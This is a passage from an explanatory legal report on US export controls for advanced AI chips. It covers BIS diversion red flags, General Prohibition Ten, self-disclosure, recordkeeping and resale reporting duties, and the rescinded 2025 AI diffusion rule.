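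Chip companies can now take less comfort from the guidance's assurance that sellers can rely on their customers. In its summary of the November 2026 rule, BIS calls for "robust due diligence" by data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters. They have to find out whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. A cautious seller would therefore check ownership in every deal, with or without a red flag. The headquarters test is another reason to check, because a seller that is wrong about where a customer is headquartered can commit a violation even if it believed the sale was legal.

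### Checks on ownership and data center capacity

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI diffusion rule and separately published guidance on the diversion of advanced chips. The guidance covers items under 3A090.a, 4A090.a and the related ".z" paragraphs, according to the Wiley Rein alert *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) describes the guidance's list of warning signs as illustrative and as a complement to the "Know Your Customer" guidance.

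Some signs concern the order itself. Reed Smith's *BIS Plans to Rescind Biden-Era AI Diffusion Rule* mentions residential addresses and sudden spikes in orders. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* adds a missing delivery or installation address and a data center that cannot confirm it has the necessary infrastructure.

BIS also recommends checking a customer's date of incorporation and ownership structure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bureau of Industry and Security adopted industry guidance on preventing diversion*. A company founded two months before a very large order may exist only to place it. Company registers often show the direct shareholders, but the seller has to trace ownership to the ultimate parent. If the seller can trace it only to a holding company with undisclosed owners, the seller has not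 completed the headquarters test.

For the data center itself, A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* lists a written attestation that the site has the infrastructure for the servers, and a visit by the seller or an independent certified auditor. Electricity supply gives the seller a simple way to test the buyer's account. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 1,000 chips need:

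125 servers × 10.2 kilowatts = 1,275 kilowatts

That is about 1.3 megawatts before cooling. If the buyer's hall has a 300-kilowatt supply, it can run at most 29 of these servers, with 232 chips, and the seller should ask where the other 768 would go. BIS also recommends evaluating whether data centers can operate servers at more than 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts is enough for roughly 7,800 H100s, so a seller that checked only sites of that size would miss many large orders.

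These checks show whether a site could use the chips on the day of delivery, but they give much less assurance that the chips will stay there.

### General Prohibition Ten

A person who had no part in a violation can still commit one by dealing with the goods afterward. General Prohibition Ten, in BIS's *General Prohibitions*, bars anyone from buying, selling, transferring, financing, storing, using, lending, transporting, servicing or disposing of an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. Section 764.2(e) repeats the ban and extends it to negotiations that facilitate these activities.

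No license exception in Part 740 overcomes the prohibition, whose text sets no time limit. An illegal shipment in 2024 can therefore restrict what an owner may do with the chips in 2030. A bank that lends against the servers also has to consider the prohibition. In a discussion of BIS's guidance to financial institutions, the law firm MassPoint notes that banks usually know less about an item than its exporter does. But banks may not rely on a customer's assurances when they have reason to know the assurances are false.

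By publishing what it knows, BIS can make it harder for companies to plead ignorance. In May 2025 it warned that certain Chinese AI chips, including some in Huawei's Ascend series, had probably been designed or made in violation of the EAR. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* argues that this "confers BIS's own knowledge onto industry". If BIS published the serial numbers of a diverted Nvidia shipment, buyers of those chips would also find it harder to say they didn't know.

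### An innocent buyer who learns of a diversion

Suppose the Shanghai group's Malaysian subsidiary used a front company in 2024 to obtain servers containing 200 H100s without the required license. The subsidiary later sold the servers to a dealer in Singapore, which resold them in mid-2026 to an animation studio in Osaka. The studio paid a normal price and received ordinary invoices. It did not violate General Prohibition Ten by buying or running the servers, because it did not know about the earlier violation.

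In December a repair company refuses to service the servers, saying that their serial numbers match those of a diverted shipment. The refusal does not prove a violation, but ignoring it could later count as willful avoidance. The studio should ask the dealer for the sales history and the repair company for its evidence. If the dealer shows that the repair company confused two batches, the studio can keep using the servers. If the manufacturer confirms the match and the dealer stops replying, the studio is probably aware of a high probability that a violation occurred. From then on, General Prohibition Ten applies to its use of the servers.

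Many of the obvious responses would also be violations. Moving the servers to a storeroom is storage, and scrapping them is disposal. Sending them back to Singapore for a refund would be a reexport, which now needs a license because of the destination as well. The studio therefore has to go to BIS, and BIS provides several routes in § 764.5(g):

- To return the servers to the United States, the studio only has to notify the director of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement. Once the servers are there, the old violation no longer requires special permission for later dealings.
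- To keep using them, it must notify the director of the violation and send a signed request to BIS's Office of Exporter Services. The request must describe the violation, the goods, the parties and the activities it wants to continue. If BIS agrees, those activities are not violations.
- To sell them abroad or within Japan, it can apply for authorization and attach its notification. If the sale would normally need no license, it can ask BIS for permission to proceed on that basis.

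Section 764.5(g) sets no deadline for BIS to reply and gives no permission in the meantime. The safest course for the studio is to disconnect the servers, keep them secure and contact BIS immediately. Even this counts as storage on a literal reading, though BIS would have little reason to penalize an owner for keeping the goods safe while waiting for instructions.

BIS's May 2026 allowance for "bona fide" data centers may not protect the studio, because BIS wrote it to address doubts about the headquarters test. Part 764 provides no compensation, so the studio would have to try to recover its money from the dealer.

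### Voluntary self-disclosure

If the studio stopped using the servers promptly, it may have no violation of its own to disclose, and reporting someone else's violation is optional under § 764.4. The dealer might have violations of its own to disclose. BIS "strongly encourages" companies to disclose their own violations to the Office of Export Enforcement and treats disclosure as a mitigating factor. Deliberately choosing not to disclose a significant apparent violation counts against the company.

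A company gets this credit only if its disclosure arrives before a US agency has learned substantially the same information from another source and begun an inquiry. The company's senior management must also have authorized the disclosure. For minor or technical violations, a company can send a short report, which may cover several violations from the same quarter. BIS generally resolves these reports within 60 days, either by taking no action or by sending a warning letter.

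For significant violations, the company sends an initial notice as soon as possible and a full account within 180 days. If BIS received the operator's notice on December 10, 2026, the full account would be due by June 8, 2027. BIS recommends reviewing the previous five years. The account must identify the parties, the goods and any licenses, and explain how the violations occurred. BIS may then close the case, issue a warning, seek a penalty or refer the matter for criminal prosecution.

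Even after a company discloses a violation, General Prohibition Ten restricts what it can do with any of the chips it still has, because the company knows that a violation may have occurred. It can ask for permission under § 764.5(g) when it files the disclosure, but permission covers only future dealings and does not excuse the original violation.

### License terms, end-user statements and shipping documents

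Under § 750.7 of the EAR, a license authorizes only the items, end uses and parties described in the application, and BIS can narrow it further with conditions. The licensee must inform the other parties named on the license, in writing, of the conditions that apply to them, and must obtain their written acknowledgment if the license requires it. General Prohibition Nine forbids violating a license's terms.

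Export conditions can govern how the recipient runs its business. To qualify for the easier review of some chip exports to China, BIS requires the exporter to certify that the recipient will screen its customers and prevent unauthorized remote access. The exporter must also list remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

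Suppose BIS licenses the operator to sell its 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian weather forecasting company, on condition that the buyer obtains approval before any resale and gives no remote access to users from China. Without those conditions, the buyer could generally resell the chips to a Japanese company in Japan without a license. It could also rent a small number to Chinese customers. The operator has to tell the buyer about both conditions.

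BIS often requires an end-user statement with a license application. Under § 748.11, the purchaser and the ultimate consignee describe the intended use and agree not to resell the goods in ways that conflict with the statement or the EAR. For many licensed sales to China worth more than $50,000, China's Ministry of Commerce issues the statement instead.

These statements have legal as well as contractual force. Section 764.2(g) forbids false statements to BIS, including indirect ones made through another person, so a buyer can violate the EAR by lying to its supplier. The section also treats every statement as continuing in effect, so if the forecasting company decides to rent its chips to outside customers, it must notify BIS in writing of any material change from what it stated. The section sets no end date for this duty.

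The destination control statement is a notice that exporters must put on the commercial invoice under § 758.6. It says that the US government controls the goods and has authorized them only for the named country and recipient. Nobody may resell or transfer them to any other country or recipient without US approval, unless US law otherwise allows it. The notice does not create a new license requirement for a Malaysian owner that wants to sell to Japan, but it makes it hard for the owner to claim it had never heard of the EAR.

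### What binds a third or fourth owner

The duties attach to later owners in different ways.

| Duty or document | Effect on a fourth owner |
|---|---|
| License requirement for its own reexport or transfer | Binds by law, even if nobody told the owner |
| § 744.24, on supplying computing power to Chinese companies | Binds by law if the owner makes a transfer with the required knowledge |
| General Prohibition Ten | Binds by law once the owner knows of a violation |
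| License conditions | Bind the licensee and named parties by law; less certain for an owner outside the license |
| An earlier owner's end-user statement | Binds the signer by law, but not the next owner |
| Destination control statement | Gives notice of duties that arise elsewhere in the EAR |
| Resale limits, audit rights and customer quotas in a sales contract | Bind by contract, and only if the owner agreed to them |

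The hardest question is whether license conditions bind later owners. BIS could argue that they bind everyone, because General Prohibition Nine applies to any person and § 764.2(a) forbids anything contrary to a license. But § 750.7 requires the licensee to inform only the parties on the license, and an owner can hardly follow a condition it has never seen. The question matters less if a later owner discovers that an earlier resale broke the license, because General Prohibition Ten then applies to the chips anyway.

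A contract can fill some of the gaps. The operator could require its buyer to obtain consent before resale and to impose the same clause on the next buyer. If a buyer leaves the clause out when reselling, the next owner has no contract with the operator and normally owes it nothing. Likewise, Nvidia's quota for non-Chinese use does not bind a company that buys servers secondhand unless that company accepts it.

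A buyer may receive a controlled chip without any notice of the export rules, even in the first shipment. The requirement for a destination control statement covers exports from the United States but not reexports, so an H100 shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia may arrive without one. The statement can also be lost later, when a liquidator auctions a failed data center's servers or a dealer removes the accelerator boards and sells them separately. Unless a license condition requires it, § 750.7 does not oblige the recipient to pass the license terms on to someone who is not a party to the license.

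US law generally keeps license information confidential, so a buyer cannot repair such a break by searching a public register and has to ask the seller for the original invoice, the serial numbers, the names of earlier owners and any license conditions. If BIS has given permission to deal with chips involved in a violation, the buyer also needs a copy of the request and the reply, because the permission may cover only the parties and activities described there. If the seller cannot explain how it lawfully obtained the chips, the buyer has to resolve red flag 22 before paying.

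## Records to be kept and reports to be filed

A buyer can check a chip's history only if earlier owners have kept their invoices, licenses and emails. The EAR require many owners to keep these records for at least five years and to produce them when BIS asks. A separate reporting duty requires companies to send BIS information without being asked. The duty to keep records can apply each time a chip is resold, but most routine reporting stops once the chip has left the United States.

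### Who must keep records

BIS's *Part 762*, the recordkeeping part of the EAR, covers exports from the United States, known reexports and in-country transfers of the exported goods, and other transactions subject to the EAR. It also covers negotiations, but a company does not have to keep a preliminary inquiry it turned down unless "a reasonably prudent exporter" would have expected the proposed deal to lead to a violation. The Malaysian operator should therefore keep the dealer's emails mentioning an engineer in Shanghai, even if it turned the dealer away.

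Part 762 applies to two groups. The first is persons "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" who take part in a covered transaction, such as a server manufacturer in California and its freight forwarder. The second is anyone, in the United States or abroad, who must keep records under another provision of the EAR. Section 762.2 lists many of these provisions, including those on licenses, end-user statements and the license exceptions for manufacturing and repairs. A Malaysian company that resells chips under a BIS license is clearly in the second group.

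The duty to keep records is less certain for a foreign company that needs no license. If the operator sells its 1,000 H100s to a company in Japan, it might need neither a license nor a license exception. It would then have to keep records only if it is "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", a phrase that Part 762 does not define. BIS could argue that dealing in goods subject to the EAR is enough. The operator could reply that this reading makes the rule's separate mention of persons abroad largely unnecessary. Keeping records is still sensible because the operator may later have to prove that the sale was lawful.

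### Which documents count

The required records include contracts, correspondence, notes, memoranda, books of account, financial records and any other records of a covered transaction. A company must keep the records it has made or received, but Part 762 does not generally require it to create new ones.

For exported firearms, BIS expressly requires a record of the serial number, make and model. The June 2026 text has no equivalent requirement for AI chips, which matters for tracing them. If the operator's invoice lists the serial number of every H100, the operator must keep the invoice, but § 762.2 does not require the operator to draw up such a list if the invoice lists only "125 servers".

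Section 762.3 exempts 36 kinds of paperwork from the recordkeeping rules, including sales summaries, packing material certificates and most warranty certificates. A seller must keep a warranty certificate issued for a foreign address if it covers certain firearms, but not if it covers an H100, even though the certificate may be one of the few documents that connect a particular chip to that address.

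Section 762.2 does not mention logs of how a data center divides its chips among customers, but they may fall under the general category of other records. An operator that limits its Chinese customers to 757 H100s should keep these logs with its contracts, because without them it would struggle to show that it stayed below the licensing threshold in § 744.24.

Companies can store records electronically if the system prints complete, legible copies, preserves the first image and logs every later change. For digital images, the system must be able to find all the records of a transaction by party, country or document number. BIS does not require search by serial number, which a repair company or later buyer would need most.

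### When each party may discard its file

Under § 762.6, a company must keep its records for five years from the *latest* of several events:

- the export from the United States
- any known reexport, in-country transfer, transshipment or diversion of the item
- any other termination of the transaction

Suppose a server manufacturer in California exports the 1,000 H100s to the Malaysian operator on June 3, 2024. The operator uses them, then ships them to a buyer in Japan on March 1, 2027. The dates below hold if Part 762 binds each party, no other event extends the retention period, and no agency has asked for the records.

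| Party | Latest event that counts | End of the five years |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, if it never learns of the resale | Export, June 3, 2024 | June 3, 2029 |
| Manufacturer, if it learns of the resale in 2028 | Reexport, March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2032 |
| Freight forwarder for the export, if it never learns of the resale | Export, June 3, 2024 | June 3, 2029 |
| Malaysian operator | Reexport, March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2032 |
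| Japanese buyer | Reexport, March 1, 2027 | March 1, 2032 |

The operator has to keep both its 2024 purchase file and its 2027 sales file until March 2032, because the resale restarts the retention period for records of the same chips. If the Japanese buyer resells the servers in 2030 and the operator learns of it, the period restarts and runs to 2035.

Section 762.6 does not specify who must know of a later sale. The natural reading is that each company's own knowledge counts, since a company cannot calculate a deadline from an event it does not know about. If the manufacturer learned of the resale in 2028, when the Japanese buyer asked for a repair, its new deadline would be March 2032, five years after the resale itself. But if the repair request arrived in 2031, the manufacturer could already have lawfully destroyed its file.

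A long service contract can also make the deadline harder to determine. If the manufacturer agreed in the original sale to maintain the servers until June 2029, BIS could say that the transaction ended only then, which would move the deadline to June 2034. The manufacturer could treat the sale and maintenance as separate transactions, but keeping both files until June 2034 would be safer.

If BIS or another government agency requests records, even informally, the company may not destroy them without that agency's written permission, regardless of whether the normal retention period has ended. The same applies to records connected with a voluntary disclosure.

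The Census Bureau's trade regulations separately require the parties to the 2024 export to keep records of it. The relevant section, reprinted by CustomsMobile as *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, requires the exporter, the foreign buyer, their agents and the carrier to keep these records for five years from export. If another agency requires a longer period, the longer one applies.

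### The November 2026 amendment

According to BIS, the November 2026 rule amends Part 762 of the EAR. Some of the changes follow from the rule's repeal of the AI diffusion rule. In June, the list of records in § 762.2 still included those under license exceptions AIA and LPP, which BIS has now removed. The new reports for sales to US-owned companies may also need an entry in the list. BIS mentions no change to the five-year retention period in its summary of the rule.

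A company that relied on one of the repealed exceptions while it was still in the regulations should keep the evidence for the full retention period, because BIS can investigate a past shipment under the rules of that time. Before discarding any records, the company should check the current §§ 762.2 and 762.6.

### Why sanctions records last ten years

A chip sale can also fall under US economic sanctions, which the Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers. Sanctions records must be kept for ten years, twice as long as export control records. According to the export software company Shipping Solutions, OFAC adopted this period in a September 2024 rule after Congress doubled the time limit for penalizing sanctions violations. The ten-year requirement took effect in March 2025.

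The Export Control Reform Act sets no limitation period of its own, so the government generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty or bring criminal charges. In April 2024, Congress extended the limit to ten years for violations of the two main sanctions statutes, but not for violations of the Export Control Reform Act.

If the California manufacturer's June 2024 shipment had violated both the EAR and the sanctions on Iran, the government would normally have until June 2029 to act on the export violation and until June 2034 on the sanctions violation. A company that keeps both kinds of records together may find it easier to keep everything for ten years than to decide which law applies to each invoice.

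Keeping records for five years can be too short even for compliance with the EAR itself. Under General Prohibition Ten, someone who knowingly uses or sells illegally exported chips commits a new violation, with a new limitation period. A company offered the H100s in 2031 may therefore need documents from 2024 that the manufacturer discarded in 2029. An owner that plans to resell would be wise to keep the purchase file for as long as it has the chips and for five years after the sale.

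### Producing records for BIS

Under § 762.7, BIS officials can ask companies in the United States to let them inspect and copy the required records. If a company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena, and the Commerce Department can ask a federal court to enforce it.

Companies abroad that have to keep records must also produce them on request, at no charge to BIS, but the section describes no equivalent court procedure for these companies. If the Malaysian operator has no US office or assets, BIS would depend on the operator's cooperation or on help from the Malaysian government. BIS could still pressure the operator by refusing licenses or placing it on a restricted party list.

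BIS also has to know whom to ask. It can request the 2027 sales contract from the Malaysian operator only if it knows the operator had the chips, and from the Japanese buyer only if it knows about the resale.

### What the export filing reveals

When goods leave the United States, the exporter or its agent normally files a description of the shipment in the Automated Export System (AES). The Census Bureau uses the data for trade statistics, and BIS and customs officials use it to look for violations. Goods worth more than $2,500 generally require a filing, as do licensed goods of any value. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so even a single-chip shipment normally requires a filing. Most unlicensed shipments to Canada are exempt.

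The filing lists the exporter, recipient and destination, along with the goods' value, quantity and export classification. It also shows whether the exporter used a license or an exception. It has no field for a chip's serial number.

A later reexport or in-country transfer has no equivalent filing, because AES covers shipments leaving the United States and some US territories. BIS would routinely receive the following information about the 1,000 H100s.

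| Event | Information BIS receives |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer exports the servers from California to Malaysia in June 2024 | AES filing |
| The operator moves 500 chips to another of its sites in Malaysia | None |
| The operator ships all 1,000 chips to the Japanese buyer in March 2027 | None |
| The Japanese buyer sells 400 chips to a German company in 2029 | None |
| The German company scraps its chips | None |

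After these events, the AES data would still show 1,000 chips going to the operator in Malaysia. The Malaysian government would probably know from its own export permits that the chips had left, but the EAR do not give BIS automatic access to those records. If BIS inspected the operator's data hall in 2028, it would have to ask where the servers had gone and then contact the Japanese buyer.

BIS may know even less about chips that never enter the United States. If a packaging company ships accelerators from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico, and the factory ships the finished machines to Malaysia, neither shipment needs an AES filing. BIS would have to learn about the first sale from Nvidia, from another government or through an investigation.

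If the buyer in the 2027 resale were instead a Malaysian company with no US parent, the operator would need a license under the November 2026 rule. Its application would give BIS the buyer's name, the number of chips and their intended use. BIS therefore learns about resales mainly when it requires a license for them.

### Reports under licenses and older rules

License conditions can require much more information than an AES filing does. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The approvals came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted in the law firm Morgan Lewis' alert *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Such conditions can let BIS learn how a buyer uses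 its chips long after delivery.

Applicants give BIS some information before it decides on a license, such as the list of remote users required under its January policy on chip exports to China (BIS, 2026). But neither license applications nor license conditions provide information about chips that need no license.

Four other reporting rules cover narrower groups of transactions:

- **Notifications before shipment.** The license exception NAC, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe as part of the October 2023 rule, lets companies send certain less powerful chips to China after notifying BIS, generally 25 days in advance.
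- **Reports on certain exports without individual licenses.** Under Part 743, exporters report some shipments to "validated end users", companies that BIS has approved to receive particular goods. BIS limits this duty to goods on its Sensitive List and exempts exports to members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinates export controls. The Sensitive List comes from that group and does not include chips controlled only under 3A090.
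- **Reports on high-performance computers.** Section 743.2 requires exporters to report shipments of powerful computers to a group of countries that includes China but not Malaysia. These reports include serial numbers and are due by the end of the month after the export. They describe the exporter's own shipment, so they reveal nothing about a later resale.
- **Reports from the start of the supply chain.** ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, a law firm alert, describes quarterly reports under § 743.9(b) in connection with "authorized" chip designers. BIS wanted more information about newer customers of foundries because it saw a greater risk of diversion there. The reports concern the manufacture and first supply of chips.

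BIS would not have learned of the operator's sale to Japan through any of these rules. An approved company may report receiving 1,000 chips, and a foundry may report making them, but neither report covers later sales.

### The new reports for US-owned buyers

The November 2026 rule comes closer to requiring routine reports on resale. In the five added countries, a seller can use the exclusion for US-owned buyers only if it files certain reports. According to Morrison Foerster, this duty falls on the "exporter, reexporter, or transferor". A Malaysian company selling secondhand servers may therefore have to report to BIS, even if it has never exported anything from the United States.

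*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026), places the reports in § 743.10 and describes them as monthly. It gives December 1, 2026 as the start of the first reporting cycle in one passage and as the first deadline in another. A seller that used the exclusion in November should check § 743.10 immediately and, if a report is already late, file it and ask BIS how to correct the delay.

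Sellers have to take the required fields for a report from § 743.10, because BIS's summary does not list them. They would in any case need the buyer's name and address, evidence of its US parent, the number and classification of the chips, and the date and place of delivery. Collecting this information before the sale is easier than asking the buyer for it at the end of the month.

Suppose the operator sells its 1,000 H100s to an American cloud company's Malaysian subsidiary on December 10 and then forgets to report the sale. BIS could treat this as a reporting violation, or argue that the exclusion never applied and that the operator needed a license. The operator could reasonably object to the second argument because nobody can know on the day of delivery whether a later report will arrive on time, but it would be unwise to rely on that objection instead of filing.

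The November rule also requires reports under the exclusion for commercial recommender systems. BIS's summary mentions a reporting condition only for US-owned buyers, so an operator could easily overlook this requirement. Before relying on the exclusion, the operator should check § 744.24 and Part 743 for who must report, what the report must contain and when it is due. It should also keep evidence of what the customer runs on the chips, because a report that calls a chatbot a recommender system would be a false statement to BIS.

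### How much of the gap remains

BIS now receives routine reports on some sales abroad. To resell an H100 lawfully in the five added countries, a company must now generally apply for a license or report the sale under the US exclusion. Some sales under a license exception, such as a delivery to a server factory, may need neither. BIS should still know much more about the secondhand market in Malaysia than it did in October 2026.

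The requirement changes little elsewhere. The operator can still sell chips to an ordinary Japanese company without a license or a report, and that company can sell them to a German one on the same terms. BIS may also lose track of chips after their first reported sale. If the American cloud company's subsidiary buys 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and moves them to its own data center in Japan, the sale must be reported, but the new requirement does not cover the reexport to Japan. Unless § 743.10 also requires updates after delivery, BIS will still have the chips recorded as being in Malaysia.

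The reports also depend on honest sellers, since someone who secretly ships H100s to China won't report it accurately. *Bureaucracy Times* raises the question of whether the government can show that the November rule as a whole improves its ability to track sensitive technology. The number of reports filed would not show this, because sellers could file a thousand accurate reports on lawful sales while one large diversion goes unreported.

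### Whether BIS should require reports on every resale

The burden of a general reporting duty would fall mostly on lawful businesses. A university that sells eight old H100s would have to learn a foreign reporting system for one transaction, and BIS would have to process its report along with those of companies selling thousands. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US research organization, reports that the Commerce Department is emphasizing enforcement while engaging less with industry, and sets out four steps to keep the compliance burden manageable. Companies that already find it hard to get answers from BIS would have even more questions about a new worldwide report.

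The reports would also raise confidentiality concerns, because they would show BIS which companies own large numbers of chips, where they keep them and when they are short of computing power. Competitors would value that information, and a foreign government might not want a US agency to have it about one of its own companies. A seller's reporting duty could also conflict with a confidentiality clause in its contract or with a local law that restricts the disclosure of business data.

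BIS would also struggle to enforce the duty against companies with no US presence. It has partly avoided this problem in the five added countries by making the report a condition for selling without a license, which gives the seller a reason to file. A German company that sells an H100 to another German company needs no license and would gain nothing by reporting. To create the same incentive, BIS would have to require a license for sales within Germany, which would revive the objections that allied governments and companies made to the AI diffusion rule.

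Even so, reports from honest owners could help BIS find dishonest ones. Suppose BIS finds that 300 of the 1,000 chips are missing from the Malaysian data hall. At present, it cannot tell from its own filings whether the operator sold them lawfully to Japan or someone diverted them to China. If owners reported lawful sales, BIS could rule out those chips and concentrate on the rest. Buyers could also ask for a copy of the seller's report, which would make it harder to pass off stolen or diverted servers as ordinary secondhand stock.

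Reports would need to include serial numbers to help BIS trace missing chips. If 300 H100s were missing and the operator reported selling 300 to Japan, BIS could not tell without serial numbers whether these were the missing chips or another batch. BIS already requires serial numbers under the EAR for firearms and some high-performance computers.

Limiting the duty to large resales would answer much of the objection about cost. BIS planned a similar threshold in 2025. One exception in the AI diffusion rule would have required sellers to send BIS a certification before shipments above 253 million TPP, JD Supra reports. That equals about 16,000 H100s, so the operator's entire batch would have fallen below the threshold. If BIS instead used the 12 million TPP threshold from § 744.24, the operator would have to report the sale of its 1,000 chips, but the university with eight would not. BIS would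 also have to add together sales to the same buyer over several months, or the operator could avoid reporting by splitting its batch into two lots of 500.

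## What the 2025 AI diffusion rule would have required

The AI diffusion rule would have required a license or a conditional license exception for almost every sale of an H100 outside the United States. BIS published it on January 15, 2025, and required compliance with most of it by May 15, but abandoned it on May 13, so its caps, certificates and reports were never used. They are still useful for comparison because the rule was BIS's most ambitious attempt to control where advanced chips go after their first sale.

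### A license requirement for every country

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a license to export, reexport or transfer chips under 3A090.a, 4A090.a and the related ".z" paragraphs "to or within any destination worldwide". The weaker ".b" chips would have stayed under the narrower 2023 requirement.

BIS wanted to know where the chips were and who was using them, partly because Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where the sales needed no license. The new rule was also meant to keep the large clusters that train the most advanced AI models in places with a low risk of diversion or misuse, whereas earlier chip rules aimed to keep even small numbers of chips away from certain countries' military and intelligence services.

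For the same reason, BIS created a control on model weights, the numerical values that a model learns in training. It covered unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, more than any openly published model was known to have used. Several conditions on chips refer to models of this size, called "frontier models" below.

In practice, the rule divided the world into three groups:

- **The United States and 18 partners.** Ten of the partners were in the European Union: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The other eight were the United Kingdom, Norway, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies based in these countries could generally receive chips without an individual license.
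- **Macau and the D:5 countries, including China.** BIS left its strict policy for them unchanged.
- **All other countries.** Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts their number at about 120. BIS capped the computing power they could receive.

BIS chose the 18 partners because their governments had measures against diversion and their companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served common interests. The list left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel and Singapore were in the capped group with Malaysia.

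### The exception for allied countries

License exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization) covered exports, reexports and in-country transfers to companies in the 18 partner countries. The company's headquarters and ultimate parent also had to be in one of those countries or the United States. A company headquartered in Japan could use AIA to receive H100s in Tokyo, but one headquartered in Malaysia could not.

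A seller using AIA had to follow four steps:

1. Tell the buyer the chips' classification.
2. Obtain a signed certificate from the buyer, which the buyer had to give only once.
3. Send the certificate to BIS before the first shipment, if the buyer was receiving a cumulative 253 million TPP.
4. Tell the buyer in writing, with every shipment, that the goods were moving under AIA.

The rule was inconsistent about the third step. Section 740.27(a) required sellers to submit the certificate and gave no minimum quantity, while paragraph (c) set a threshold of 253 million TPP for that requirement. BIS's explanation of the rule supports applying the threshold.

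The certificate would have restricted resale much more than current law does. The buyer would have had to promise not to pass the chips to any company located or headquartered outside the allied group without BIS's authorization, and not to rent them to such companies for training frontier models. A Japanese owner could have sold its H100s to a German company under AIA, but would have needed BIS's authorization to sell them to a Polish one.

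### The exception for small quantities

License exception LPP (Low Processing Performance) was for buyers outside the allied group that wanted relatively few chips. Each buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or 1,699 H100s, from all sellers combined. BIS said this was well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models. That many H100s would take about 344 days to perform 10²⁶ operations at their theoretical peak speed for 8-bit numbers, and real training runs are much slower. However, a buyer that used its full allowance in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have had about 5,100 H100s.

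The buyer had to certify to the seller that it was within the limit, and the seller had to send BIS a copy of the certificate within 30 days of the shipment. For shipments above about 3.2 million TPP, or roughly 200 H100s, the seller also had to notify BIS in advance. Once a buyer had reached its yearly limit, it had to tell BIS itself. The regulation defined the buyer as the "ultimate parent entity", so a group could not increase its allowance by creating subsidiaries.

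LPP covered exports and reexports but not in-country transfers, and it required the seller to ship directly to the final owner rather than through a distributor. The Malaysian operator could have used it to send eight H100s to a university in Jakarta, but would have needed an individual license to send them to one in Kuala Lumpur. BIS did not explain the difference. It probably designed LPP for new chips arriving from a manufacturer and gave little thought to the secondhand market.

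The rule was also unclear about which countries could use LPP. Section 740.29 excluded only Macau and the D:5 countries. But § 740.2, which lists the only exceptions available for advanced chips in D:1 and D:4 countries, omitted LPP. On a literal reading, a buyer in Saudi Arabia could not use LPP, although BIS described it as open to every country in the middle group.

### The exception for manufacturing

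Unlike LPP, license exception ACM (Advanced Compute Manufacturing) covered in-country transfers. A packaging company in Penang could have transferred accelerators to a nearby server factory without a license, and neither the delivery nor the storage would have counted toward Malaysia's cap.

The finished goods had to be for customers outside Macau and the D:5 countries, unless BIS had authorized otherwise. Companies owned or controlled by a foreign government could not use ACM. Companies shipping under it had to record how many controlled items entered and left each facility, and update those figures at least every six months. They did not have to send the figures to BIS unless it asked for them.

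### Validated end users

Companies that wanted far more chips could apply to become validated end users through a program that BIS had opened to data centers in October 2024. The AI diffusion rule split the program into a universal status for companies from the allied group and a national status for companies from elsewhere, except Macau and the D:5 countries.

A company with universal status could build data centers in any country except Macau and those in D:5 under a single authorization. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its total AI computing power within the allied group and could place no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. A Japanese cloud company with 100,000 H100s, for example, could have placed up to 25,000 outside the allied group, with up to 7,000 of those in Malaysia.

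National status would have covered one country at a time and limited the chips a company could have there. The limit would have risen from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000. BIS set these figures to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size BIS expected leading developers to need.

Validated companies also accepted extensive duties concerning later movements of their chips:

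- **Resale.** Their status did not allow them to sell chips to someone else, at home or abroad. They needed separate authorization for that.
- **Relocation.** A company with universal status had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries under that authorization, and 180 days before chips arrived at a new data center.
- **Reports.** Every six months, companies had to account for their chips at each facility, including any they had resold, relocated, lost or scrapped, and name the recipients of transfers. Those with national status also had to list their current customers.
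- **Records.** They had to keep records of their compliance for five years and allow BIS to inspect them on site.
- **Theft and disposal.** They had to report theft, loss or tampering in transit within 30 days, and dispose of old chips in a way that BIS could verify.

The reporting deadlines were inconsistent. Section 748.15 set them at January 15 and July 15, while the supplement containing the detailed duties set them at February 1 and August 1.

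The security standards came mostly from the US government's requirements for its own sensitive systems. Data centers had to meet the federal FedRAMP High standard, with an annual check by an accredited outside assessor. Server rooms could not have windows, and a site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government or military. They also had to remove controlled AI chips and certain network equipment made by Chinese companies from their supply chains. BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026, to meet the main physical, cyber and personnel standards.

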